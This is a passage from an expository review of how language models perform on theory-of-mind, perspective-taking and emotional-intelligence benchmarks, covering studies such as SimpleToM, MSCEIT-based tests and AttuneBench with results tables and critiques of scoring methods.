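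Models did best on emotions, desires and figurative or indirect language, where most scores fell between 80% and 95%. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about people who hide their feelings. The average across all models was about 95% on questions about someone who wants several things at once.

The models did worst on perception tasks, which include Level 2 perspective-taking, such as working out how an arrangement of objects looks from another person's position. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The human annotators nearly always agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 also scored only 62% on the See-Know task, in which a model must judge whether someone who has not seen something can know about it. Children learn this early, and it is closely related to the inference that models missed in the transparent bag story.

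Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn about feelings from the huge amount of text describing them, but have no perception from which to learn what seeing is like. That may be right, but the researchers also told the models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Picturing a scene from the other side takes several steps, so some of these scores might rise if models could write the steps down. The benchmark may also favor GPT-5.1, which generated most of the questions.

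The low perception scores matter less for a chatbot than for a robot, because a chatbot rarely has to imagine how a table looks from the opposite chair. The See-Know result is more relevant, because an agent drafting an email to a colleague has to work out whether that colleague received the earlier messages. If it gets this wrong, the email will be confusing.

### Coordinating without communicating

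Most items in CogToM are still a story followed by a question, a format models have seen many times in training. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to the characters in the best-known false-belief story, replaces the story with a game. Two copies of a model see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. They need to find a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on because each expects the other to choose it.

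In one round, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If both players know each other's profession, the best choice is "stitches", which fits both. In a second version, the tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows only that the partner knows this. The surgeon can base a choice only on surgery, and the tailor can foresee this, so both should choose "scalpel". In a third version, neither knows anything about the other, and the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", the only word with no link to either profession.

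The three versions use the same words and professions, and only the players' knowledge of each other changes, so a model that picks words by association will fail at least two of them. The instructions state exactly who knows what, so the model doesn't have to infer it, but it does have to keep track of it and act on it.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only full-size frontier model among them, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two versions. Most of the others did so only about 20% to 30% of the time in the second version, usually because the player who knew more did not account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew anything, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to think about what the other player knew.

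The third version is open to dispute. A clever surgeon might look at the list, guess that "fabric" belongs to the other player, and choose "stitches". Nobody has given the game to pairs of people, so it isn't clear how many would choose "bicycle". But this ambiguity doesn't explain most of the failures, because the usual mistake was to choose the word that went with the player's own profession. The game also doesn't test how well a model would coordinate with anyone other than a copy of itself.

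In some failed games, the models correctly described both players' knowledge in their reasoning but then chose the wrong word. This failure would not have shown up in a test made up only of questions about who knew what.

### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured the difference between stating what someone knows and using it. Their benchmark has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story does not mention what Mary sees or thinks. It comes with three questions:

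1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She isn't, because nobody can see through the can.
2. Will Mary pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know about the mould.
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

Each answer depends on the one before, so someone who understands that Mary doesn't know about the mould should have no trouble with the other two questions. Models answered the first question almost perfectly but often answered the others as if she knew. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% on average.

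| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% on a two-way question shows a consistent error, since guessing would average about 50%. GPT-4o nearly always called Mary's purchase unreasonable. The wording may be partly responsible, because "Was that reasonable?" could also mean "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?" The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, but most of the strong models still scored at least 30 points lower on it than on the awareness question. Gu and colleagues also report that people are more consistent than models across the three questions.

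The models did better when reminded of what they had already worked out about Mary's ignorance. With the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment. GPT-4o improved from 50% to 83% on behaviour, but only from 15% to 42% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. The models seemed to need the relevant fact in the prompt, and some still seemed unable to use it to judge an action.

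People also sometimes fail to use what they know about another person's perspective, as Keysar and colleagues' experiment with the bag showed. But the listeners in that experiment had to respond quickly to a spoken instruction, whereas Mary's story is only two sentences long.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on both of the harder questions, but the gap remained large. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and stronger ones have appeared since, so these figures may overstate the gap for today's best models.

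### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Most tests measure only prediction. The researchers say testers can assume that a person who predicts well will also act on the prediction, but can't assume this of a language model, because its answers to different questions about one situation may not come from one consistent line of reasoning.

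The researchers' main example is rock, paper, scissors against a partner who plays the same move for 100 rounds. A player who notices that the partner always plays rock, for example, should play paper from then on. The researchers measured adaptation by regret, which is the reward the best possible play would have earned minus the reward the model earned. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best reply earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

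In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, little better than random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral, another open model of the period, did better, with a regret of 0.54, but it also fell far short of acting on what it could predict. Choosing evenly among the three moves is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock fifty times in a row.

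To find the cause, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play. Its regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned from a table of past moves and rewards. Adding an instruction to maximise the reward lowered Llama's regret to 0.15, and then removing the table of payoffs lowered it to 0.10. These models apparently had trouble reasoning over a long prompt full of moves and scores, which is a different problem from misreading the partner.

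The simple program also makes it harder to treat success at this game as evidence of theory of mind. It predicted and adapted well just by recording what had happened, without representing anyone's beliefs or wishes. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what an agent can do, not how it does it. On their definition, the game can show that a model fails to adapt, but a good score does not show that the model understands that its partner has a mind.

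A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model that learned to write out a long chain of thought before answering, closed the gap against a partner who never changes. Its regret was 0.07, slightly better than the simple program's, even though it predicted the partner's next move correctly only 64% of the time. The gap remained when the partner responded to its moves, as people in a conversation do, and its regret rose to 0.91.

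The argument also assumes too much about people, since Keysar's listeners did not always act on what they knew. A tester who wants to know how well a person or a model adapts to others should therefore watch them do it.

### Bringing about a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The test-taker has to make a character hold a given belief, rather than read a story and say what a character believes. The test-taker can only move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, and the characters believe what they see.

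Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The agent can bring Liam into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then move the machine to the lobby. The plan fails if Liam sees the move. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve a belief about somebody else's belief.

The researchers gave 600 of these tasks to six models and to 40 people, who each did 15. For the models, they also turned every task into an ordinary story with questions about who believed what, to compare acting and answering on matched items. The table gives success rates, calculated from the researchers' counts, for the four stronger models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly.

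| Model | Passed the questions | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the four models were much better at answering questions about what others believe than at acting on those beliefs. GPT-5, a newer model, had no such gap and was the only one to outperform the human participants on this task. Its success varied more than people's did between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which suggests that it relied more on the wording of the task.

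GPT-5's answers were also a poor guide to whether it would achieve its goals. It achieved 82% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had answered incorrectly.

The comparison with people has some limits. The participants used a click-and-drag display instead of text, and the researchers kept only those who had passed two easy trial tasks. The characters also go wherever the agent sends them, whereas real people might refuse to leave the kitchen or become suspicious of the request.

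GPT-5 scored about 80% on the planning task but only 64% when it had to predict what shoppers like Mary would do. One likely reason is that each goal in the planning task explicitly mentions somebody's belief, while nothing in Mary's story signals that beliefs matter. This would also explain why some models improved after a reminder and why Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a hint in the hardest version of the word game. Ordinary conversations are more like Mary's story than the planning task, because people seldom say that they are missing information and often don't know it.

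### Perspective-taking prompts and longer reasoning

If models fail because they do not consider what a character believes, a better prompt might help. SimToM, a method proposed by Wilf and colleagues in 2023, uses two prompts. With the first, the model cuts the story down to the events that a given character knows about. With the second, it answers the question using only this shortened story. In Vicki's case, the first step removes the part in which Denise moves the violin. The shortened story still states that Vicki put it in the blue container, so the model needs only ordinary reading to find the answer.

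SimToM should help most when a model knows more than the character does, just as Eyal and colleagues' instruction to imagine another person's perspective helped people only with the violin story. It also relies on the model to decide correctly what the character has seen, the step that went wrong in the transparent-bag example. And before using the prompt, someone has to realise that a perspective matters, and whose.

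Riemer and colleagues tried a related technique in which the model first predicts its partner's move and then uses that prediction when choosing its own. This reduced Llama 3's regret at rock, paper, scissors from 0.44 to 0.26, but the model still did much worse than the simple program.

The other obvious remedy is to let models reason for longer, but the evidence for it is mixed. In 2023, Shapira and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on false-belief stories from 70% to 73%, but lowered its score on questions about everyday social situations from 79% to 72%. In *SimpleToM*, a similar request raised GPT-4o's score on the behaviour question from 50% to 63%, while Llama 3.1 405B's score stayed about the same. None of the three models tested this way reached 40% on the judgment question.

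One of GPT-4o's answers shows how reasoning can go wrong. In the scenario, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox towards a community garden. A venomous snake is hidden inside the toolbox. GPT-4o had to say whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and call animal control. It listed the facts, noted that the snake was dangerous, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away. The reasoning was otherwise sensible, but GPT-4o never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

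When o1, a model that reasons before answering, used its high-effort setting, its score on the behaviour question rose only from 58.8% to 60.2%, which is within the margin of error. The earlier o1-preview had scored 84.1% on the same question, higher than o1 at either setting. In the word game, prompts that asked for reasoning tended to reduce lucky matches, but they increased correct matches only for the most capable models.

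Training a model to reason does not always produce reasoning about beliefs. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers to theory-of-mind questions. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) became more accurate and learned to write out who believed what. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer also became accurate, even on new questions, but their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful. Ordinary training on examples, which did not teach the models to write out their reasoning, often worked just as well.

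## What do emotional intelligence tests measure, and why do models do so well on them?

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions, in oneself and in others. Language models beat the average person on several written tests of it, often by wide margins. This isn't very surprising, since they learn from an enormous amount of writing about feelings. It is harder to say whether such knowledge amounts to emotional intelligence, partly because the tests cover only some of the abilities in the definition, and partly because psychologists have always found it hard to decide which answers are right.

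### The four branches

Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who founded the field, later developed the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) with David Caruso. Their model divides emotional intelligence into four abilities, which psychologists call branches. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has 12 types of question. The table gives one type for each branch.

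| Branch | Ability | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Recognising emotions in faces, postures and other signals | Which emotion does the person in this video show? |
| Using | Relating emotions to thinking and bodily sensations | Which task would suit someone in this mood? |
| Understanding | Knowing how emotions arise, combine and change | How might this person's feelings change after the event? |
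| Managing | Guiding one's own and other people's emotions | Which response would improve the mood of the person in this story? |

The using branch, which Mayer and Caruso's team now call "connecting emotions", is the hardest to measure. In a sample of 3,000 people, its reliability was only .56, compared with .70 to .75 for the other three branches. Understanding and managing had an estimated correlation of .91 in the same sample, so this test barely distinguishes them. Perceiving correlated less strongly with the other branches, at .52 to .57, and Mayer and colleagues wonder whether the pictures require additional skills. A high score for understanding is therefore only a rough guide to how well someone reads faces.

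### Testing people and asking them about themselves

The MSCEIT is an ability test, so test-takers solve problems and are scored against an answer key. On a self-report questionnaire, people instead rate how well statements such as "I manage my emotions well" describe them. Mayer and colleagues gave their 3,000 participants both kinds of measure, and the scores correlated at −.07. People's ratings of their own emotional skill were essentially unrelated to their test performance, much as Weis and Süß found for social skills in general.

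*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Dalal, Negi and Picca gave language models a self-report questionnaire and compared the models' answers with human norms. Its 30 items covered wellbeing, self-control, emotionality and sociability. Parks and colleagues object that many of the items assume inner experience and a stable self, which they believe models lack. But the scores would be hard to interpret even if models did have feelings, because people have feelings and their self-reports still don't predict their tested ability. A model's description of itself also depends on how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

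### Where the right answers come from

Unlike with arithmetic, people can easily disagree about what somebody would feel or ought to do, so test builders need a way to decide which answers are correct. *QEPro*, a paper on a test for French managers, describes consensus scoring, which treats the most common answer as correct. Another method is to ask experts. On the original MSCEIT, if 81% of the experts had chosen an option, a test-taker who chose it received 0.81 points. Test builders can also derive the answers from a theory of emotion.

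Consensus scoring cannot identify people who understand emotions better than the majority, because they lose points whenever the majority is wrong. Expert scoring was supposed to fix this, but *Ability of university-level education to prevent age-related decline in emotional intelligence* reports that expert and consensus scores on the MSCEIT correlate above .90. Either most people are good judges of emotion or the experts share their mistakes. Scoring answers against a theory of emotion doesn't rely on agreement among people, but these theories are disputed and fit the evidence imperfectly.

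For the new MSCEIT, eight psychologists studied summaries of the research, discussed their disagreements and dropped questions that had no clear answer. This makes the answer key easier to defend, but it also removes ambiguous situations, which may be the ones where emotional skill matters most. Sometimes the best answer depends on what the person wants. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* gives the example of someone who hides their anger when a supervisor criticises them. This works well if they want to stay on good terms with the supervisor, but less well if they want to keep their self-respect.

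Two tests that Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts published in 2008 show how the scoring works. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) has 42 questions. In one question, Kevin has been in the same job for a few years when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The test-taker chooses whether Kevin is most likely to feel pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt. Joy earns one point and the other answers earn nothing.

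The answer key comes from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate events. Something good is definitely going to happen to Kevin, and the story doesn't mention anything he did to bring it about. If he had reached a goal by his own actions, the theory would predict pride. Someone in Kevin's position might well feel proud, since people seldom get promoted for no reason, but a test-taker who chooses pride on that basis gets no credit.

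The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) has 44 questions about what to do in a given situation. In one, Surbhi starts a job where he knows nobody and nobody is very friendly. The choices are to enjoy himself with his friends outside work, concentrate on doing the job well, make an effort to talk to people, or look for a better workplace. The test-taker earns a point for choosing the action that experts considered most effective. The final score on each test is the share of questions answered correctly.

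### Reading the Mind in the Eyes

Neither of these tests involves looking at anyone. In another test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people match words to photographs of eyes. Researchers often use it to measure how well people recognise mental states.

The Eyes test may not measure what its name suggests. The photographs came from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them were feeling, and the answer key relies on what judges agreed they looked like. Some of the words are difficult, which favours people with a large vocabulary. The pictures also leave out the situation. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) speak of recognising "apparent" emotion because a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements alone don't reliably show what someone feels. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also found that scores on the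 Eyes test barely correlate with scores on the Strange Stories. A high score would show that a model shares people's impressions of faces, which is useful, but the model might still be wrong about the feelings behind them.

### What the models scored

In an early study, *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on three of the four branches of the original MSCEIT. They used the Russian version and left out the picture questions, which GPT-4 could not yet handle well. People's scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. In three attempts, GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions, 103 to 110 for managing them and 85 to 88 for using them. The researchers also asked it to explain 25 of its answers. Nineteen of the answers were correct, but GPT-4's explanations for five of those were meaningless.

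Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) give the most detailed comparison of models with people in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five written tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. Gemini, the lowest-scoring model, averaged 76%.

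| Test | Task | Models | People, original studies | People, later studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Identify an emotion or its cause | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Identify two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts after a setback at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% | 54% |

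The first two tests cover understanding emotions and the other three cover managing them. None covers perceiving or using emotions. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) has a part on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but the researchers didn't use it.

The human average of 56% comes from the test builders' first trials of their tests, whose participants included Australian undergraduates, online workers, and students and staff at a university. In the second part of their project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests to 467 people in the United States and Britain, who averaged 62%. The models lead this group by 19 points rather than 25, and by 9 rather than 26 on the STEM. The comparison is imperfect because the later participants took shortened versions of the STEU and STEM, but it suggests that 56% is a rather low estimate of what people can do.

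The second part mainly tested whether ChatGPT-4 could also write such tests. After the researchers corrected its mistakes on the five originals, it wrote a new version of each. Another 434 people compared the scenarios and judged 88% of the new ones not to be very similar to any original. Each of the 467 participants then took the old and new versions of one test, without knowing that a model had written one of them.

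The average scores were almost identical, at 62% for the original tests and 63% for the new ones, but scores on some individual tests differed widely, in opposite directions. People scored 93% on the new STEM, which was far too easy, but only 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at .46 on average. ChatGPT-4 could evidently write plausible questions about emotions, but someone would still need to try them out on people before using them as a test.

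In the same data, the original tests had an average correlation of .32 with another test of emotional intelligence and .24 with a vocabulary test. Campbell and Fiske would have wanted a bigger difference. Several of the original tests were quite unreliable, which lowers both correlations, so these results don't prove that the tests measure vocabulary. But they do make it harder to treat a score as a precise measure of emotional intelligence.

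Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions and how to regulate them. In their view, ChatGPT-4 meets the standard for cognitive empathy, the ability to reason accurately about what other people feel rather than share those feelings. They acknowledge that the tests were developed in Western countries and have a clear structure that real conversations lack.

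### Three explanations for the high scores

The simplest explanation is that people have written down most of the knowledge the tests require. Novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks describe what makes people jealous, how disappointment turns into anger, and what helps somebody who is nervous about a speech. In line with this, models tested on the CogToM benchmark did best on questions about emotions and desires, and worst on questions about what people can see. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, questions that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models (a correlation of .46), which suggests that both may rely on similar cues in the text.

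The answer keys may also favour models. The five tests in this study used keys based on theories and expert judgment, so the correct answer is the recommended one, which models also learn from text. Consensus scoring, which treats the most common answer as correct, should suit models very well too, because they learn to predict what people write.

The GECo Regulation test shows why this might matter. In one question, you finish a major project and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You choose the two thoughts you would be most likely to have. Accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and remembering the client's praise both count as healthy responses. Blaming yourself or deciding that the boss is always unfair scores no points. Someone who knows which thoughts are healthy but admits that they would be furious loses points. A model has no such habits to report, so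 it can pick the healthy answers.

The results fit this explanation. The models outscored the people in the original studies by about 30 points on the two GECo tests, which ask people what they would think or do, but by only 18 points on the two tests of understanding. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how people behave rather than how much they know about emotions.

Experts' answer keys can also be wrong, or at least debatable. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a question in which you are the best man at a wedding and saw the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. The day before the wedding, the bride, who is also a close friend, asks whether you noticed anything unusual. According to the experts, you should advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to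 the groom is marked wrong, though plenty of tactful people would probably do that. GPT-5 scored 57% on the English questions of this type, and it's hard to know how many of the answers marked wrong were actually bad.

Having the test questions in their training data is unlikely to be the main reason the models scored so well. The complete lists of STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends questions are available online, so they could easily have been in that data. But the models scored highest on the GECo Regulation test, whose questions are under copyright and could not be reprinted by the researchers.

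Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, dealt with this problem by choosing a teamwork test whose answer key had never been public. The test has 12 situations, and its builders had asked 109 experts to rate the possible actions. Scores can range from −24 to 24. A group of 276 people applying to become pilots averaged 14.2, while the five chatbots averaged between 13.9 and 19.4, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring highest. However, in one situation, none of the chatbots chose the best action in any of their ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did.

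Models do much worse on some newer questions. Lv and colleagues had experts write new questions in Chinese and English, and nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged between 40% and 64% on those with fixed answers. Many of these questions required choosing from 62 emotions instead of four or five, and only an exact match counted. The hardest questions were about hidden emotions, and no model got more than 39% of these right in English. For example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, but the experts' answer was dissatisfaction.

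These results suggest that a score of 81% depends a good deal on having a short list of options and a story that makes the feeling fairly plain. They don't show that the earlier scores came from memorised answers, because the new questions differ in format as well as content. The researchers also compared the models with one another and not with people, who might struggle to choose between 62 emotions too.

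### When the answer depends on who is asking

How Kevin feels about his promotion doesn't depend on who is asking. But many chatbots now remember facts about their users, and Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether these facts affect how models answer the STEU. They wrote two profiles for each of 30 imaginary users, one privileged, with money and good connections, and one disadvantaged. Before the test, nine people looked for questions whose answer might reasonably vary with someone's background, and the researchers removed the nine questions that raised doubts. They then gave 15 models the remaining questions with and without a profile.

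Most models did worse when given a user profile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without one, 80% with a privileged user's profile and 77% with a disadvantaged user's. Llama 3.2 90B scored 85%, 65% and 62% in the same conditions. Among the exceptions, GPT-OSS 20B improved from 64% to about 70%. Some of the smaller changes mean little, since each of the 33 remaining questions was worth three percentage points. But several models used the profile in their written reasoning to work out how the character felt.

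Fang and colleagues emphasise that several of the better models answered more accurately for privileged users. The gap reached about five points for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, whether the model was given a user profile affected accuracy much more than whose profile it was. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote STEM questions as problems that the user had and wanted advice on. Claude 3.7 chose good advice less often for women and non-binary users than for men.

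Changing another irrelevant detail, a person's gender, had no clear effect. Herbert and colleagues changed the gender of the person in 1,000 descriptions of scenes and had six models choose from 26 emotions. Only four of 155 comparisons between men and women were statistically significant, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. But the researchers compared total counts for each emotion, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

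The models in Fang and colleagues' study presumably knew as much about emotions with a profile as without one. They failed to apply this knowledge when the prompt contained something that looked relevant but wasn't. The setting in which people use models can therefore make them perform worse than a test suggests. This casts doubt on one advantage that Schlegel and colleagues see in language models, which is that they can perform at their best in every interaction, while people get tired or moody.

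### Is knowledge of emotion enough?

Parks and colleagues, whose work Inflection AI funded, argue that tests like these are too narrow. People express emotions through their faces, voices and timing, so a purely written test measures something more like skill with emotional language. Emotions also develop over time, and a single question can't show whether a model would notice that it had upset someone and put things right. Even a model that names the correct emotion may not respond helpfully. They propose a pass-or-fail safety test for each intended use, and separate scores for how well a system senses, explains and responds to emotions and adapts to different people.

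They also want the scores to reflect whether a system uses its skill to help people, because they consider somebody who exploits other people's feelings less emotionally intelligent. A company does need to know this before it releases a chatbot for lonely teenagers. But it would be clearer to measure skill and good intentions separately, because social intelligence can make someone with bad intentions more dangerous, as it did Thorndike's confidence man.

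The best reply to the criticism that these tests are too narrow is that knowledge of emotion is part of emotional intelligence. The understanding branch has included this knowledge from the start, and people's scores don't depend on whether they learned about jealousy from experience or from novels. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article for general readers, Schlegel's team argue that the ability to both solve and write such tests shows a high level of conceptual understanding.

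This is convincing for the understanding branch, as long as the model can still use its knowledge when there are distractions, but less convincing for managing emotions. Recognising the best of four responses is easier than thinking of one, and a model can choose the right way to treat a crying colleague without having to work out what to say. The correlation of .91 between understanding and managing on the MSCEIT 2 suggests that people's scores have a similar problem: the questions about managing emotions may mostly measure how well people understand them.

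## Can a model read and answer the feelings of the person it is talking to?

When a test question is about a fictional character, such as Kevin, who unexpectedly learned of his promotion, the test builder has to decide what the character feels. A real person in a conversation can report their own feelings, and researchers can check other people's guesses against that report. People score surprisingly low on this kind of test, and so do language models. Yet readers often prefer a model's reply to a distressed person over one written by a human, so responding well to a feeling may not require naming it exactly.

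### Letting the speaker set the standard

Around 1990, the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed a way to measure empathic accuracy, the ability to infer what another person is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. Two people talk while a camera films them. Afterwards, each watches the recording alone, pauses it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches the recording again, pausing where the partner paused, and guesses what the partner wrote. Raters score how closely each guess matches the partner's report. In another version, people who took no part in the conversation watch the recording and guess.

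For *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) filmed students arguing about which films were most influential, then showed 16 short clips to 197 other students. One speaker had reported feeling "BORED!" at the end of a clip. Guessing that the speaker was bored and uncomfortable earned a viewer two points, guessing "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned one, and guessing that the speaker was interested earned none. On average, viewers earned 6.87 of the 32 available points, or 21%.

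This is a normal result. In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes put the average score at about 20% for strangers and 30% for close friends, with married couples scoring the same or slightly higher. Guessing only from the conversation's general theme and stereotypes would score about 5%, and scores rarely exceed 60%. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) report a lower average, 9%, for 326 White American students who watched interviews with men from the Middle East. Men in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* scored about 20% when guessing their partners' thoughts, no better than Ickes's average for strangers.

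People find it hard to read each other partly because speakers don't say everything they think. While one man in Hodges and Kezer's study was saying that he didn't like to describe himself, he was thinking about an idea he had recently had. Words are still the most useful clue. Hall and Schmid Mast gave some viewers the full video and others only the sound, a transcript or a silent video. According to Hodges and Kezer's summary, people who heard the conversation did about equally well with and without the picture. Those who read the transcript did worse, but still better than those who watched the silent video. Like the transcript readers, a chatbot has the words but not the tone of voice.

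General knowledge also helps. To Hodges and Kezer's surprise, guesses that fitted stereotypes about Middle Eastern men tended to be more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* similarly notes that people can do fairly well on a questionnaire about personality traits by knowing how members of a group tend to describe themselves. Language models have a lot of this knowledge, so a score slightly above zero would not show that a model had understood a particular person.

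Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, argue that the standard for judging accuracy more or less has to come from the person who has the thoughts and feelings. That person may forget some of them or prefer not to mention them.

Even with this standard, the choice of task matters. Some researchers have speakers move a slider to show how good or bad they felt throughout a recording, then measure how closely viewers' ratings rise and fall with the speaker's. Hodges and colleagues report that scores from the two methods were uncorrelated in a study that used both. A viewer can also follow the rises and falls while consistently overestimating how happy the speaker is, an error that *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* treats separately from poor tracking.

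Some researchers now prefer the name "inferential accuracy" because the skill does not imply kindness. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses the skill to take an opponent's money.

### Two hundred conversations with chatbots

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to language models. Eleven American adults held 200 typed conversations with chatbots about randomly assigned topics, such as debt, dating and pets. The chatbots ran on eight older models, with GPT-4o mini used in 119 of the conversations. Most conversations lasted five or six turns.

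Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation, using a standard list of 20 words such as "inspired" and "jittery". They could also tag any turn with words from the list to record a change of mood or a strong feeling. After the conversation, they went back through it and did three things for every turn:

1. They answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, such as whether it gave advice before asking any clarifying questions. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have wanted.
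2. They read a second reply, which the chatbot wrote after receiving these preferences, and then wrote a third reply themselves.
3. They compared the three replies in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

The researchers then showed the conversations, one turn at a time, to eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote its own reply before seeing the chatbot's. It then guessed the participant's mood tags, both sets of yes-or-no answers, and how the participant had ranked the three replies. Like people who watch one of Ickes's recordings, these models never talked to the participants.

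In the table, every score runs from 0 to 1. Guessing at random would give 0.5 for choosing the preferred reply.

| Model | Emotions, exact match | Emotions, partial credit | What the reply did | What the person wanted | Preferred reply | AI judge's rating of own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.843 | 0.767 | 0.646 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.250 | 0.844 | 0.774 | 0.637 | 0.844 |
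| MiMo v2 Pro | 0.138 | 0.263 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.598 | 0.782 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.136 | 0.276 | 0.832 | 0.802 | 0.560 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.141 | 0.261 | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.538 | 0.826 |
| Mistral Large | 0.137 | 0.227 | 0.862 | 0.827 | 0.517 | 0.796 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.251 | 0.841 | 0.791 | 0.512 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.133 | 0.278 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.503 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.138 | 0.265 | 0.839 | 0.799 | 0.470 | 0.807 |
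| Grok 4 | 0.135 | 0.269 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.461 | 0.795 |
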